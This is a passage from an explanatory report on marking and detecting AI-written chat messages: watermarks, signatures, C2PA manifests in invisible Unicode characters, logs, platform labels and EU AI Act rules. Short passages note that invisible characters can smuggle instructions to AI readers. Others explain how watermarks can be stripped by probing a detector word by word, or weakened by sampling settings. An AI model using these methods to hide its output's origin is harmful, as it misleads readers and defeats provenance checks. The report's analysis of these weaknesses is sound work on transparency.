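*Who Gets Flagged?* (2026) argues that watermark detection can be biased because the strength of the mark depends on the text, which varies between languages and communities. A platform that used one threshold for everyone might catch most automated accounts in one language and few in another. The platform would have to check its error rates separately for each language, and for a pooled test this would require long message histories from real people in every language.

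### Who could pool messages

A pooled test needs a message history and a detector, and few organisations have both. A messaging platform has the histories, but the model providers control the detectors. A provider has the key and perhaps a log of what its model wrote, but it usually can't see which account sent the text or what employees typed between the generated messages. A researcher could test an export of a public group, or histories donated by volunteers, if a provider allowed access to its detector. Someone who receives a single message from a stranger can't run a pooled test.

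The platform cannot screen end-to-end encrypted messages, because only the devices in the conversation can read them. The app could run the test on the user's phone, but it would need the watermark's secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could forge or remove the mark. If the app instead sent the text to the provider for testing, the conversation would no longer be private.

Pooling messages raises a strong privacy objection even where a platform can read them, because testing a whole account reveals something about a person's habits rather than about a single text. To find the AI messages in the example above, the platform would have to examine 950,000 messages that people wrote themselves. It would also have to link each person's messages over weeks or months, and someone could later use those records for other purposes. The platform might permanently label someone a suspected bot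 because they use a model to translate their messages.

Linking would become even easier if the watermark identified the user. *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (2024) describes a system in which the provider assigns each user a separate watermark at registration and later traces content to the user whose watermark matches most closely. This could connect one person's messages across several accounts, which would help against spammers but could also expose whistleblowers. Anthropic's watermark doesn't identify users, so it can't be used this way.

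Pooling messages raises fewer objections when the target is a business. If a company claims that people answer its help chat, a consumer group could ask 30 ordinary questions and pool the replies. If the model's replies had 70% green tokens, 30 short replies would be more than enough for a clear result, even if employees wrote half of them. The group would test only messages sent to it, so it would not need anyone's private chat history. It would still need access to the right detector, and it would need to vary its questions, because 30 copies of the same template would count as one. Even a positive result might only mean that employees use a model to polish their replies.

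## Whether metadata or a signature can travel with a chat message

A digital signature works on a message as short as one word, whereas a watermark test needs many tokens, from one long text or many short ones. But the signature has to stay with the message, and chat messages are easy to separate from anything attached to them.

### What a digital signature proves

The parcel company needs two linked keys to sign messages: a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Its software reduces the message to a hash, a short string of bytes that changes completely if one character of the message changes. The software then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The customer's app recomputes the hash from the text it received and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.

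In one common scheme, the hash takes 32 bytes and the signature 64, whether the company signs the word "Yes" or its 2,000-token report on late deliveries. Signing doesn't alter the words, so it doesn't depend on how much freedom the model had in choosing them. A signed "Yes" is as hard to forge as a signed report, as long as the cryptography is sound and the private key stays secret.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. A certificate from a trusted issuer can link the key to the parcel company's name. But the signature doesn't prove that an AI wrote the message. The company can sign "an AI wrote this" or "an employee wrote this", and either signature will verify. Even an honest provider's record can mislead, since a user can paste a poem into a chatbot, ask for it back unchanged and receive a signed record that a model generated it.

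Short signed messages are also easier to reuse out of context than long signed reports. If the company signs only the word "Yes", someone can move it from under "Can I still change the address?" to under "Will you refund me?", and the signature will still be valid. The signed data must therefore include context such as the time, a conversation identifier and the message being answered. Bontcheva and colleagues require a timestamp in signed metadata wherever the system has access to the time, which helps but doesn't tie an answer to its question.

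If the signature check fails, the reader learns only that the text and the signature don't match. Someone may have changed a delivery time in the message, or an app may have replaced a straight apostrophe with a curly one. The reader learns even less from a missing signature, because a person may have written the message, a model may have written it without signing it, or someone may have copied a signed message without its signature.

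### Signed files

The signature has a fixed place in a file. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes a record called a manifest, which has three main parts: assertions, which are statements about the content, such as that an AI system generated it; a claim, which bundles the assertions together; and a claim signature, which protects the claim. The Code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC says no other technology meets the Code's criteria for signed metadata.

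The Code requires signed metadata only for text inside a file, such as a PDF, Word document or HTML file. It calls this containerised text.

C2PA has a method for HTML pages, which would include a web page with a chat window. It puts a manifest, or a link to one, in the page's head, which the browser doesn't display. Each page can have only one manifest, and a chat page changes with every message, so the company would have to sign the page again after each reply. Even then, a customer who copied one reply would not copy the manifest with it.

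Signing an exported transcript is more practical. If the help chat offered the customer a PDF of the conversation, the company could sign the whole file, including the 30-token message and any "Yes" in it. The transcript could record which replies came from the model and which from an employee, and would keep each answer next to its question. The customer could send the file to a consumer group without losing the signature. This would be useful in a dispute, but few customers would download a transcript just to find out whether they were talking to a machine.

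Files lose their metadata too. Signatories to the Code must try to preserve the metadata on files that users feed into their systems, and their terms must forbid deliberate removal. Online platforms run by signatories are only encouraged to preserve it. None of these rules helps when a manager copies a paragraph from a signed PDF into a chat, because the manifest stays in the PDF.

### Invisible characters in plain text

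C2PA also has a method that hides the manifest in the text itself using variation selectors, which are invisible Unicode characters. A variation selector normally follows a visible character and selects one of its forms, such as the colour version of an emoji. Unicode has 256 of them, and a byte has 256 possible values, so each selector can stand for one byte.

The hiding works with any data. Butler, in *Smuggling arbitrary data through an emoji*, gives code that hides the five letters of "hello" behind a smiley, and calls the technique an abuse of Unicode. C2PA adds a fixed structure so that software can find and check what it hides. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* comes from a company that helped write this part of the standard and sells signing services. It handles a message roughly as follows:

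1. The signing software creates a manifest for the message.
2. It puts a short header in front of the manifest, with an eight-byte tag, a version number and the manifest's length.
3. It converts each byte of the header and manifest into a variation selector.
4. It adds the selectors to the end of the message, after another invisible character that marks where they start.

A checker looks for the tag, converts the selectors back into bytes and separates them from the visible text. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a second implementation, the checker then converts the visible text to a standard Unicode form before hashing it, because "é" can be either one character or an "e" followed by an accent, and apps may switch between the two when someone copies the text. If an app replaces straight quotation marks with curly ones, however, the conversion doesn't undo the change and the hash won't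 match.

#### How much it adds to a short message

The parcel message has 139 visible characters. If its manifest took 2,000 bytes, a modest size for one that includes a certificate, the message would have more than 14 invisible characters for every visible one. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text on the internet, 16 of the selectors take three bytes each and the other 240 take four. If all byte values were about equally common, the hidden part would take nearly 8,000 bytes, about 57 times as much as the visible text.

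The manifest is small next to a photo, so storage is rarely a problem, but length limits can be. The visible message fits in a single SMS. With the manifest added, the phone would have to use a 16-bit encoding that fits only 67 units in each part of a long message, so the message would need about 60 parts.

The company could save space by hiding only a 64-byte signature, which would add about 250 bytes to the message. The checker would then need to get the certificate and the rest of the record from somewhere else. C2PA's implementation guidance allows for this with manifest repositories, which store manifests outside the content when a format has no room for them. The message would still need a link to its manifest, or the checker would have to search for the manifest by the message's words, which would raise the same problems as a log.

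#### What happens when someone copies the message

Encypher says the invisible characters persist when people copy and paste, but gives no test results. Even if every app kept them, copying only part of a message would cause problems. The characters come at the end, so a customer who copies only the first sentence leaves them behind. Copying only the second sentence may keep the manifest, but the hash will no longer match the text.

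Copying a whole conversation is worse, because if ten replies each have their own manifest and the customer pastes them into one email, the email will contain ten manifests. Encypher's software reports an error when a text contains more than one. The method works best for a single complete passage. *c2pa_unstructured_text* notes that the C2PA specification recommends it only where no other way of embedding is feasible.

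Apps also have good reasons to remove or reveal hidden characters. Butler points out that these characters can get data past human moderators and secretly mark copies of a message to trace a leak. They can also hide instructions to an AI model that reads the text. An app that deletes all unusual invisible characters would protect its users from these tricks, but it would also delete C2PA manifests.

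The people who maintain Unicode object to the method for other reasons. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, say it uses valid characters in a way that breaks the standard's rules, since a selector is supposed to modify the character before it. They acknowledge that C2PA put the data where it is unlikely to interfere with searching or displaying text. They also worried that EU regulators might expect metadata even in a plain .txt file, but the final Code has no such provision.

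According to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026), its technical committee discussed the method's fragility, security and conformance at length in January, then recommended a formal liaison with C2PA. Two months later, in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed a much tougher response, in which software would show each misplaced selector as a missing character, usually a small box, instead of ignoring it.

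Their definitions allow a selector only directly after a visible character or a space. C2PA's run of selectors follows an invisible character, so every selector in a C2PA manifest is misplaced. In an app that adopted this rule, the customer would see the parcel message followed by about 2,000 boxes. The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* includes revised wording on variation sequences and conformance, so companies that build on this method take a considerable risk.

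#### Can language models find hidden marks?

People can remove hidden characters with a simple script, and may not even need one. In *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods*, Hellmeier (2025) hid the words "Secret Message" in dummy text using ten older methods. Some add invisible characters, and others swap ordinary spaces or letters for lookalikes. Two were designed for SMS. Hellmeier then asked six language models whether each text contained a watermark.

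GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro detected all ten marked texts and correctly identified the original as unmarked. Claude Sonnet 4 missed one method, while the small Teuken 7B model missed nine. The test included only one unmarked text, so it gives little evidence of how often the models would wrongly flag ordinary text.

Reading the hidden words was harder. When Hellmeier told the models which method he had used, none of them recovered the full message. When he also gave them the source code, GPT-5 recovered it from five of the ten texts.

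Hellmeier didn't include C2PA's method among the ten, and his experiments didn't test whether the characters survive in messaging apps. It doesn't matter for C2PA whether a model can read the manifest, which is meant to be public. The detection result matters more, because someone who wants to pass off a chatbot's reply as their own could ask another chatbot whether it contains anything hidden, then retype it or remove the hidden characters. But they couldn't move the manifest to a different text without breaking the hash.

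ILP Foundry's *A Unique Unicode Approach to Large Language Model Output Encoding* proposes a separate character set for AI-written text. Even a single copied word could then keep its mark, which isn't possible with a C2PA manifest or a watermark. But the mark would not be a signature, and anyone could remove it by converting the text back to ordinary letters. ILP Foundry argues that hiding the text's origin would then be legally unambiguous and so easier to prosecute.

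The plan needs the Unicode Consortium's approval, which seems unlikely. Constable and Hadley report that the Consortium's committee had already considered two special characters for marking AI text and broadly agreed that such information belongs in a layer above the text.

### Signing the envelope

Every email has headers, such as the sender and date, that mail software reads separately from the body. Two widely used systems sign emails without having to hide anything in the wording.

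The first, DKIM, works between mail servers. When the parcel company sends an email, its server hashes the body, signs that hash together with selected headers, and adds the signature in a new header. The company publishes the public key in the domain name system. The customer's mail server looks up the key and checks the signature, usually before the customer sees the email. A valid signature shows that the company, as the domain's owner, took responsibility for the message, even if the body is only "Yes".

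The second, S/MIME, works between the sender's and recipient's mail programs. The sender's program signs the content with a certificate for that email address and attaches the signature as a separate part of the email. The recipient's program checks the signature and can show a badge. This gives the customer more direct evidence than DKIM, but the sender needs a certificate and the recipient needs a program that supports S/MIME.

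Both systems could protect a statement that an AI wrote the email, though neither indicates this on its own. With DKIM, the company could add a disclosure header and sign it. With S/MIME, it could put the disclosure in the signed content. Email also has an old header, Auto-Submitted, which marks messages that software sent without a person's involvement. It exists mainly to stop automatic replies from answering each other, and it doesn't cover a model's draft that a person sends.

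A 2025 draft called AI Content Disclosure Header would let a website state in a response header whether AI generated or helped with the content. It was submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the standards for email and much of the web. The header covers a whole response, so a page that mixes replies from a model and an employee would need to label each reply separately. The header isn't signed by default, but a separate IETF standard for signing web messages could protect it.

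The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group uses that signing standard to let automated agents identify themselves to websites. If the parcel company's customer sent an AI agent to change the delivery address, the company could check which operator ran the agent. This does not help a person who receives a message from a bot.

A messaging app could copy the email model. The parcel company's software would sign each reply together with the time, its place in the conversation and a label such as "AI-generated". The customer's app would check the signature and show the label. The company would have to sign last, because its software may add a greeting or fill in an order number after the model has finished, and either change would invalidate a signature from the model's provider. The scheme also works only if the app has a field for the label and the company labels its messages honestly.

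The main weakness of signed metadata is that it is lost when someone copies the text. If a customer pastes a company's signed reply into another app, that app sends the text under the customer's name, without the company's signature. Forwarding an email by hand has the same effect, because the customer's server signs it as a new message. Small changes in transit can also break a signature. For example, mailing lists often add a footer to each email, so the body no longer matches the DKIM hash.

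A signature that survives can reveal more than the sender wants. A DKIM signature can prove years later that a leaked email is genuine, and journalists used such signatures to check leaked emails during the 2016 US election. The cryptographer Matthew Green therefore suggested in 2020 that Google publish its old private keys, so that anyone could forge signatures made with those keys and they would no longer prove anything. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, avoids the problem by authenticating messages with keys that both sides know, so the recipient can be sure who sent a message but can't prove it to anyone else.

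AI messages can be labelled without losing this protection, since Signal's approach would be enough if the aim is only to tell the customer that a machine is answering. But the company has to use a signature that others can check if the customer needs to show a court a promise made in the chat. That seems reasonable for a business's help chat, but it would be a bad default for private conversations.

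### Looking a message up in a log

The Code allows logging, in which the provider keeps the record and attaches nothing to the message. Checking a text against the log doesn't require the messaging app's cooperation, and it still works after the text has been copied, as long as the words stay the same.

The simplest kind of log stores a hash of each reply. To check a message, the provider hashes it and looks for the same value in the log. Exact matching needs little storage, since a billion 32-byte hashes take 32 gigabytes, but it fails if even one character of the message has changed.

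A log can still match a message after small edits if it stores hashes of overlapping runs of words. The parcel message has 24 words, so it has 20 runs of five words. If the customer changes "noon" to "midday", five of those runs change and the other 15 still match. A complete rewrite would leave few or no matches.

#### Why short phrases match too often

Identical texts always have the same hash, whoever wrote them, although different texts almost never do. If a provider's models write a billion replies a day and one in 100,000 is exactly "You're welcome.", the provider's log of hashes gains 10,000 entries for that reply every day, and the same words typed by a person will also match. Many chat messages are just as short, so a log would often be useless for them.

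The provider can narrow the search if it knows where and when the message appeared. Suppose the parcel company's model writes "You're welcome." 20 times in a ten-hour day. If an employee types the same words, the chance that the model also wrote them in the same minute is about 3%. An identifier for the conversation would eliminate almost all accidental matches.

This method avoids the theoretical limit on detecting short replies only because most of the evidence comes from the time and place of the message rather than its words. The provider has to store that information and the customer has to supply it, so a stranger who has only a screenshot of "You're welcome." can't use the method.

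#### The privacy cost

A log of replies also partly records what people asked. If a model writes "Your test results suggest an iron deficiency", the reply reveals the question and something about the user's health. So the Code's rule against logging more than the model's output protects users less than it seems to.

Even if the log stores only hashes, an outsider who obtains it can guess short messages. If the parcel company has 50 depots, ten possible arrival times and 24 possible deadlines, there are 12,000 versions of the parcel message. An ordinary computer can hash them all in less than a second and see which ones are in the log. The provider can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each hash, but then the customer's device can't compute the hash on its own. In the simplest design, the customer would have to send the message itself to the provider.

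For that step, the Code also encourages providers, where technically feasible, to ask for something derived from the text that doesn't reveal its meaning. A provider that receives the text itself must delete it straight after the check. Anyone can get a signed copy of the result on request, with a hash of the text, a timestamp and an identifier for the detection tool. A fact-checker could use this copy to show what the tool returned for an exact message, though it would not make a weak match stronger.

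#### Why a log isn't enough under the Code

The Code doesn't explain in detail why logging alone is not enough, but several reasons are fairly clear. Rewritten text no longer matches the log, and the Code's privacy rules make the log incomplete, so a missing match may mean only that the provider has deleted the entry. Each provider also has its own log, so a customer who doesn't know which model wrote a reply might have to ask every provider. Finally, the AI Act requires providers to mark their output, and logging leaves the text unmarked.

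A log is more useful for settling a specific dispute. If the parcel company denies that its model promised a refund, the provider could search its log of the company's replies for that conversation, provided the company had allowed logging and the entry still existed. The company may well have its own chat history, which would be simpler to check but easier for the company to alter.

### Comparing the four methods

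For a message that stays in the chat, signing the envelope is the best of these options because it works even for a single word and the app can show the result immediately. A signed transcript is better when the customer needs a record to pass on. Invisible characters are the only way to keep a signature with pasted text, but they work only if every app along the way preserves them, and Unicode's maintainers want to make these characters visible.

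| Method | Minimum length | After copying | Privacy | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata in a file | None | Survives if someone sends the intact file, but not if they copy the text out | Identifies the signer and may include other details | The program that creates the file and any service that processes it |
| Manifest in invisible characters | None, but it can be many times larger than the message | Survives only if the whole message and all hidden characters do | Carries data that readers can't see | The sender's software and every app the text passes through |
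| Signature on the envelope | None | Lost | May let the recipient prove to others who sent the message | The sender's service and the recipient's app or mail server |
| Provider's log | Enough words to be distinctive, unless the time and conversation are known | Survives exact copying and sometimes small edits | The provider keeps a record of replies | The model's provider, and users who allow logging |

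## What model APIs and messaging platforms allow

A reply from the parcel company's model passes through software run by three companies before the customer sees it. The model's provider decides whether the text carries a watermark, the parcel company decides what to do with the text, and the messaging platform decides what appears beside it.

### Which model APIs add a watermark

The parcel company gets its replies through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. If it uses Claude, its developers don't need to switch the watermark on, because Anthropic applies it at the model level. Text from both the API and the Claude apps carries the watermark in every country. Customers can't turn it off, according to *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text*, a briefing by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The watermark also covers Claude models that a company rents through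 Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service.

Signed metadata for files is less consistently available. Anthropic adds it only where a service lets Claude create files, and Anthropic's list of such services doesn't include Google Cloud. A parcel company that used Claude through Google Cloud would have to sign its PDF reports itself.

Since 5 October 2026, API customers in any country have been able to turn on OpenAI's textGrain watermark for some models, though Rijo notes that OpenAI has not said which. The watermark is off by default. In October, OpenAI was still working with cloud companies to offer the option through their services. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI marks text only for eligible users in the EU, so if an employee at the Leeds depot drafts a reply in ChatGPT, a customer in Dublin will probably receive unmarked text.

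The French company Mistral announced its marks on 2 December 2026. According to Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, the marks are on by default in Vibe, its chat app, but developers who use its API or its Studio platform have to opt in. They can turn marking on for a single request or for a whole organisation, according to *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata* (Williams, 2026).

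Vibe also marks text from other companies' models, so a positive result would not prove that one of Mistral's models wrote the text. It doesn't mark transcribed speech or text that its software reads from images, which makes sense because the software is only supposed to copy words that already exist.

Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reports that Google already watermarks most of its AI-generated text. It is unclear from this whether Gemini API replies are watermarked and whether developers can switch the watermark off.

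| Provider | Text watermark in its own chat app | Text watermark in its API |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | On worldwide | On, and customers can't turn it off |
| OpenAI | On for eligible users in the EU | Off unless the developer turns it on |
| Google | On in the Gemini apps | Unclear |
| Mistral | On in Vibe | Off unless the developer turns it on |

A business that adds a model to its own help chat normally does so through an API, so with OpenAI or Mistral the replies will go unmarked unless someone at the business knows to turn the setting on. The opt-in lets developers leave the watermark out of text that only another program will read, where it has little purpose. But Bontcheva and colleagues encourage providers to put the watermark in the model itself, so that businesses building on it don't each have to add their own.

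When a company runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the model's output is watermarked only if the company installs watermarking software. Mistral made this easier in summer 2026 by releasing such software as open source.

### Settings that weaken the watermark

Developers can also weaken a watermark without meaning to. Anthropic warns that text from six of the 19 models it lists may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the temperature, top_p or top_k setting from its default. The six are Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5.

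Temperature, top_p and top_k control how random the model's choice of words is. Top_p restricts the choice to the most likely words that together reach a given probability, and top_k restricts it to a fixed number of the most likely words. Anthropic's API has a default temperature of 1 and accepts nothing higher, so developers can only lower it, which makes the text more predictable.

Suppose the next word has a 60% chance of being "grey" and a 40% chance of being "overcast". At a temperature of 0.2, the chances become 88% and 12%. The average score in the first round of SynthID-Text's tournament then falls from 0.62 to 0.55, compared with 0.5 for unmarked text. If every word in a text were a choice like this one, the detector would need about five times as much text. With top_p at 0.5 or top_k at 1, only "grey" remains and the watermark has no effect.

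Anthropic doesn't give a reason for its warning, but this loss of choice probably explains at least part of it. Developers often lower the temperature of a customer-service agent to make its answers more consistent. If the parcel company runs Haiku 4.5 at a temperature of 0.2, it could send thousands of replies with a weak watermark or none, without anyone there noticing. The newer models don't carry the warning. Anthropic may have made their watermark work with these settings, or may no longer let developers change them.

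A watermark's settings may also need to change with the language. Li Xiang, first author of OpenAI's textGrain paper, said in an interview with 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号*, that the method should work in any language, but that settings tuned on English can't simply carry over to Chinese, which has a different vocabulary and statistics. A business that serves customers in several languages therefore can't assume that OpenAI's published detection rates apply to every language.

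### What the company's own software changes

The company's software sometimes changes the model's reply before sending it. It may add greetings and order numbers, or cut the reply to fit a length limit. Passing the reply through a separate translation service replaces nearly every word, so the watermark will probably not survive.

Many chat agents split a reply into a few short bubbles because that looks more natural than one long message. This leaves fewer tokens for watermark detection if each bubble is tested separately. SynthID-Text's detector has to skip the first four tokens of each text, so it can score 56 tokens of a 60-token reply tested whole, but only 48 if the reply is tested as three 20-token bubbles.

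The company can tell the platform whether a model or an employee wrote each reply, but only in a form that the platform accepts.

### What messaging platforms show

To deliver the reply, the company's software sends the platform a request containing the recipient and the message text. Few platforms let the software also mark the text as AI-written in that request.

| Platform | Label on a bot's account | Way to flag one message as AI-written | Hidden data that a sender can attach | After forwarding, quoting or export |
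|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Yes, but not when a bot answers through someone's own account | None | Up to 64 bytes behind a button | A forward names the bot unless the user hides the name |
| Discord | "APP" tag | None | A short code behind a button | A forward drops the author's name and tag |
| Slack | "APP" tag | None that readers see | Structured metadata that other apps can read | A shared message names its author, and exports keep the bot's ID |
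| WhatsApp Business | Shows a business, not a bot | None | A tracking code that goes back to the business only | A forward drops the sender's name, but an exported chat keeps it |
| X | "Automated", if the owner turns it on | "Made with AI", mainly for images and video | None | Reposts and quotes link to the original |
| Reddit | "App" label for registered apps since 2026 | Only through post tags that a community creates | None | Crossposts link to the original |
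| Bluesky | If the owner adds one | Senders can label a post, but there is no standard label for AI text | Extra fields, which the app ignores | Quotes link to the original |
| RCS (the successor to SMS) | Shows a verified business, not a bot | None | A short code behind a suggested reply | A forward arrives as a new message from whoever sends it on |
| Email | None | A header that most mail programs don't display | Any header | An ordinary forward drops the headers, but attaching the original email keeps them |

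Discord and Slack have the most dependable labels because bots there have a separate type of account and the platform adds the tag. But the tag means only that software sent the message. A simple program that sends "Your parcel has left our depot" whenever someone scans a barcode gets the same tag as an agent running on Claude.

On WhatsApp and RCS, the customer sees the parcel company's name and perhaps a badge confirming that the business is genuine. Messages look the same whether an employee or a model wrote them. WhatsApp requires businesses that automate their replies to give customers a direct way to reach a person, so an agent that follows the rules will at some point offer to connect the customer with one.

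Telegram labels its bots but also lets them send messages without that label. With Telegram Business, a shop owner can connect a bot that answers customers through the owner's ordinary account, so the customer sees a message from the owner. The Bot API has a field that names the bot behind such a message, but only for messages sent from the business's side.

Twitter, now X, used to show on each post the name of the app that had sent it, so readers could often recognise posts from automation software. The company removed those names in late 2022. An account's owner can still label the account "Automated", and the label also shows the account of whoever runs the bot.

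Slack allows the most detailed record. The parcel company's software could attach a type such as "ai_reply", the model's name and the time to a message. Another app in the same workspace could read this data and display a label or collect statistics, but an employee reading the channel would see no label unless someone had built an app to display it.

Platforms also limit message length, which affects watermarks. An ordinary post can have up to 280 characters on X and 300 on Bluesky. At the parcel message's ratio of characters to tokens, that is 60 to 65 tokens, well below the EU Code's 200-token threshold. Paying X users can write longer posts, which could reach the threshold. A thread of four full ordinary posts could also reach it, but only if someone tested the posts together. Telegram and WhatsApp accept messages of up to 4,096 characters, or almost 900 tokens.

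### What survives when someone passes a message on

Forwarding removes most of these labels. On Discord, the forwarded message contains the text but not the author or the "APP" tag. On WhatsApp, it is marked "Forwarded" but doesn't show the original sender's name, so the recipient can't tell whether the parcel company's reply came from the company or a friend. Social networks do better because a repost or quote usually links to the original, where a reader can check the account. No platform in the table keeps the label when someone copies the text. A screenshot can preserve more than a forward because it includes any tag that was on the screen, but it is easy to fake.

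The only flag that works on all nine platforms is a notice in the message itself. emailexpert's *Brussels publishes AI Act transparency guidelines* (2026) reports that the European Commission gives the example of an email from an AI agent to a person, which should have an AI notice at the top. The Commission also wants AI-generated content to be labeled on the content itself, rather than in metadata or in a caption that someone can crop out.

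Adding "Automated reply: " to the parcel message lengthens it from 139 to 156 characters, which still fits in a single SMS. The notice survives forwarding, export and translation, as long as people pass on the whole message. But because it is only text, the customer can delete it, an employee can leave it in place after rewriting the reply, and a prankster can put it in front of any message.

### Text pasted from an ordinary account

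None of these labels helps when a person copies a reply from a chatbot and sends it from their own account, because the platform receives the same request as if the person had typed it. The model's provider knows that its model wrote the text, but no API lets the platform learn this or lets the provider learn where the text was sent.

The messaging app could notice that the user had pasted the text, but people also paste addresses, tracking numbers and drafts from their own notes. An AI agent controlling someone's web browser is even harder to detect, because it can type into the message box and click "Send" as the person would. Discord forbids people to automate ordinary accounts, but it can enforce this rule only when it detects the automation.

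A watermark can survive pasting, but even light editing weakens it. 樊 reports that in OpenAI's tests, swapping 10% of the words in 400-token passages for synonyms cut the detection rate from 92% to 66%. Someone editing a pasted reply to sound more like themselves could easily change that many words.

Some platforms have turned to methods that need no mark. Axios reports that LinkedIn is testing a button that lets readers report that a post "seems like AI slop", and that Substack has built in Pangram's AI detector. Such reports reflect opinions about a post's quality as much as evidence of its origin. Short messages also give style detectors less text to analyze.

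Platforms could identify AI-generated text much more reliably when it comes from their own writing tools. When someone uses Gmail's "Help me write" feature, for example, Google runs both the model and the mail program, so it knows which words its model wrote. It could put a flag in the email's headers without a statistical test. Some people might object, since many use such tools just to fix their grammar and might not want every recipient to know.

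### Who may check a message

Bontcheva and colleagues propose that anyone who may be exposed to a system's output should be able to check for free whether the system produced a given piece of content. They would let providers with fewer than a million monthly users charge people who send very large numbers of requests, if the detector is expensive to run.

The main exception is watermarks in free-form text, for which the Code allows expert-only access. Experts with a legitimate need include regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society organisations. Most of these groups get unlimited free use of a provider's detection tools. The customer who receives the parcel message isn't on the list, but a consumer group that takes up their complaint could be.

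Anthropic's private preview is open to much the same groups. It also admits some businesses that are legally required to check their own Claude output, so the parcel company might get access to the detector even though its customers can't. OpenAI decides on applications case by case, and Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that a newsroom could apply. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and reveals nothing about the user or the conversation.

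Pictures are far easier to check than text. Anyone can upload an image or audio file to OpenAI's public verification page, and according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance*, developers have been able to build the same check into their own software since July 2026. A customer who receives an AI-generated picture of a parcel locker from the help chat can check the picture, but not the sentence below it.

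Mistral has been more open and offers a detection API and a public verification page. But Williams describes the page as a tool for checking files, so it would suit a PDF better than two sentences copied from a chat.

### Finding the right detector

Even an approved fact-checker has a practical problem, because a message doesn't show which company's model wrote it. The Code requires signatories to deal with this by 2 February 2027. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out four options:

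- a standard API that sends each query to the relevant detectors;
- a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use;
- a shared detector, run by a group of signatories that others can join;
- another solution that works comparably well.

With a standard API, the fact-checker would submit the text once. But if the software then sends it to every provider's detector, the chance of a false positive rises with each one. With five detectors that each have a false-positive rate of 1%, an unmarked text has about a 5% chance of being flagged by at least one. With 20 detectors, the chance is 18%. To bring it back to 1%, each detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05%. By the green-list formula, a text with 70% green tokens would then have to be 144 tokens long to be flagged, instead of 92.

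The standard API would also send a private message to companies that had nothing to do with it. The Code's rules on deleting submitted text would apply to all of them, but the customer may not want 20 companies to receive a message about a medical delivery just to learn which one's model generated it.

A signpost would avoid both problems by naming the provider at once. It could work well in images, which have plenty of room, and the Code's second draft would have required a publicly readable watermark in images, audio and video. In a short text, however, it would use up the word choices that the watermark itself needs. Naming one of 16 providers takes four bits, and the parcel message has only three or four words that could each be one of two alternatives. Bontcheva and colleagues rule out solutions that make other watermarks less robust. Invisible characters could hold a signpost of any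 length, but apps may strip them out.

A shared detector still has to test several keys, but its operator can set one overall false-positive rate and correct for the number of tests. The message could also stay with that one operator. A shared detector looks like the most promising option for chat text, although competing companies would have to trust the operator with their keys or let it query their systems.

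None of this gives the customer access to the detector, and software that can identify the right detector is no use without that access.

### Should everyone be able to check?

OpenAI keeps its text detector off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. For chat messages, missed watermarks may be the bigger danger. By the earlier estimates, OpenAI's and Google's methods would miss 85% to 93% of marked 30-token replies. A customer who tested such a reply and read "no watermark found" might wrongly conclude that a person had written it, which would leave them worse off than if they had not tested it.

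Public access to a detector would also make the watermark easier to remove. Someone with unlimited use of it could change one word at a time, keeping each change that lowered the score, until the detector no longer flagged the text. The Code therefore allows providers to limit the number of requests and asks them to protect their detectors where open access could compromise the watermark. Restricting access makes this attack harder, but a single dishonest user with access could still carry it out.

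On the other hand, the AI Act is meant to help people recognise AI-generated content, and a mark they can't check doesn't do that. The title of Stellman (2026) describes this problem: *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Restricting access to the watermark check also doesn't stop suspicious readers from testing a text, since they can already use a style detector such as Pangram.

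A provider could reduce the risks of a public detector by making it very cautious. The detector could answer "too short to test" instead of "no watermark found" when given a short text, and flag a text only when the chance of a false positive was below 1 in 100,000. If people tested a million unmarked texts a day, such a detector would wrongly flag about ten, compared with 10,000 at a false-positive rate of 1%.

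The stricter threshold would miss many more watermarks. If the scores of OpenAI's detector roughly follow a normal curve, its detection rate would fall from 80% to about 14% at 200 tokens, and from 95% to about 38% at 400. Newer methods may miss fewer. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91% to 95% for 256-token texts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. By the same rough calculation, the method would still detect between 57% and 68% at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

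A cautious public detector therefore looks feasible for replies of several hundred tokens. The Code encourages providers to work with messaging platforms to build detection into the platforms' apps. A customer could then press and hold a long reply to test it without knowing which company's model might have written it. The app would have to report that the parcel message is too short to test.

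## What the law asks of chatbots and short text, and whom it reaches

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has separate rules for conversations with AI and for the text AI generates. Article 50(1) requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI. Article 50(2) requires a machine-readable mark in whatever the system generates, and Article 50(4) requires a visible label on some published text. None of these provisions mentions length. The exemption for very short text comes from the voluntary Code and applies only to the machine-readable mark.

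### Who owes what in a help chat

If the parcel company builds its help chat on a model it rents through an API and runs the chat under its own name, it is a provider under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines give a chatbot developed in-house as an example. The company must then both inform the customer and mark the replies. If it instead buys a finished chatbot and uses it without changes, those duties fall on the seller.

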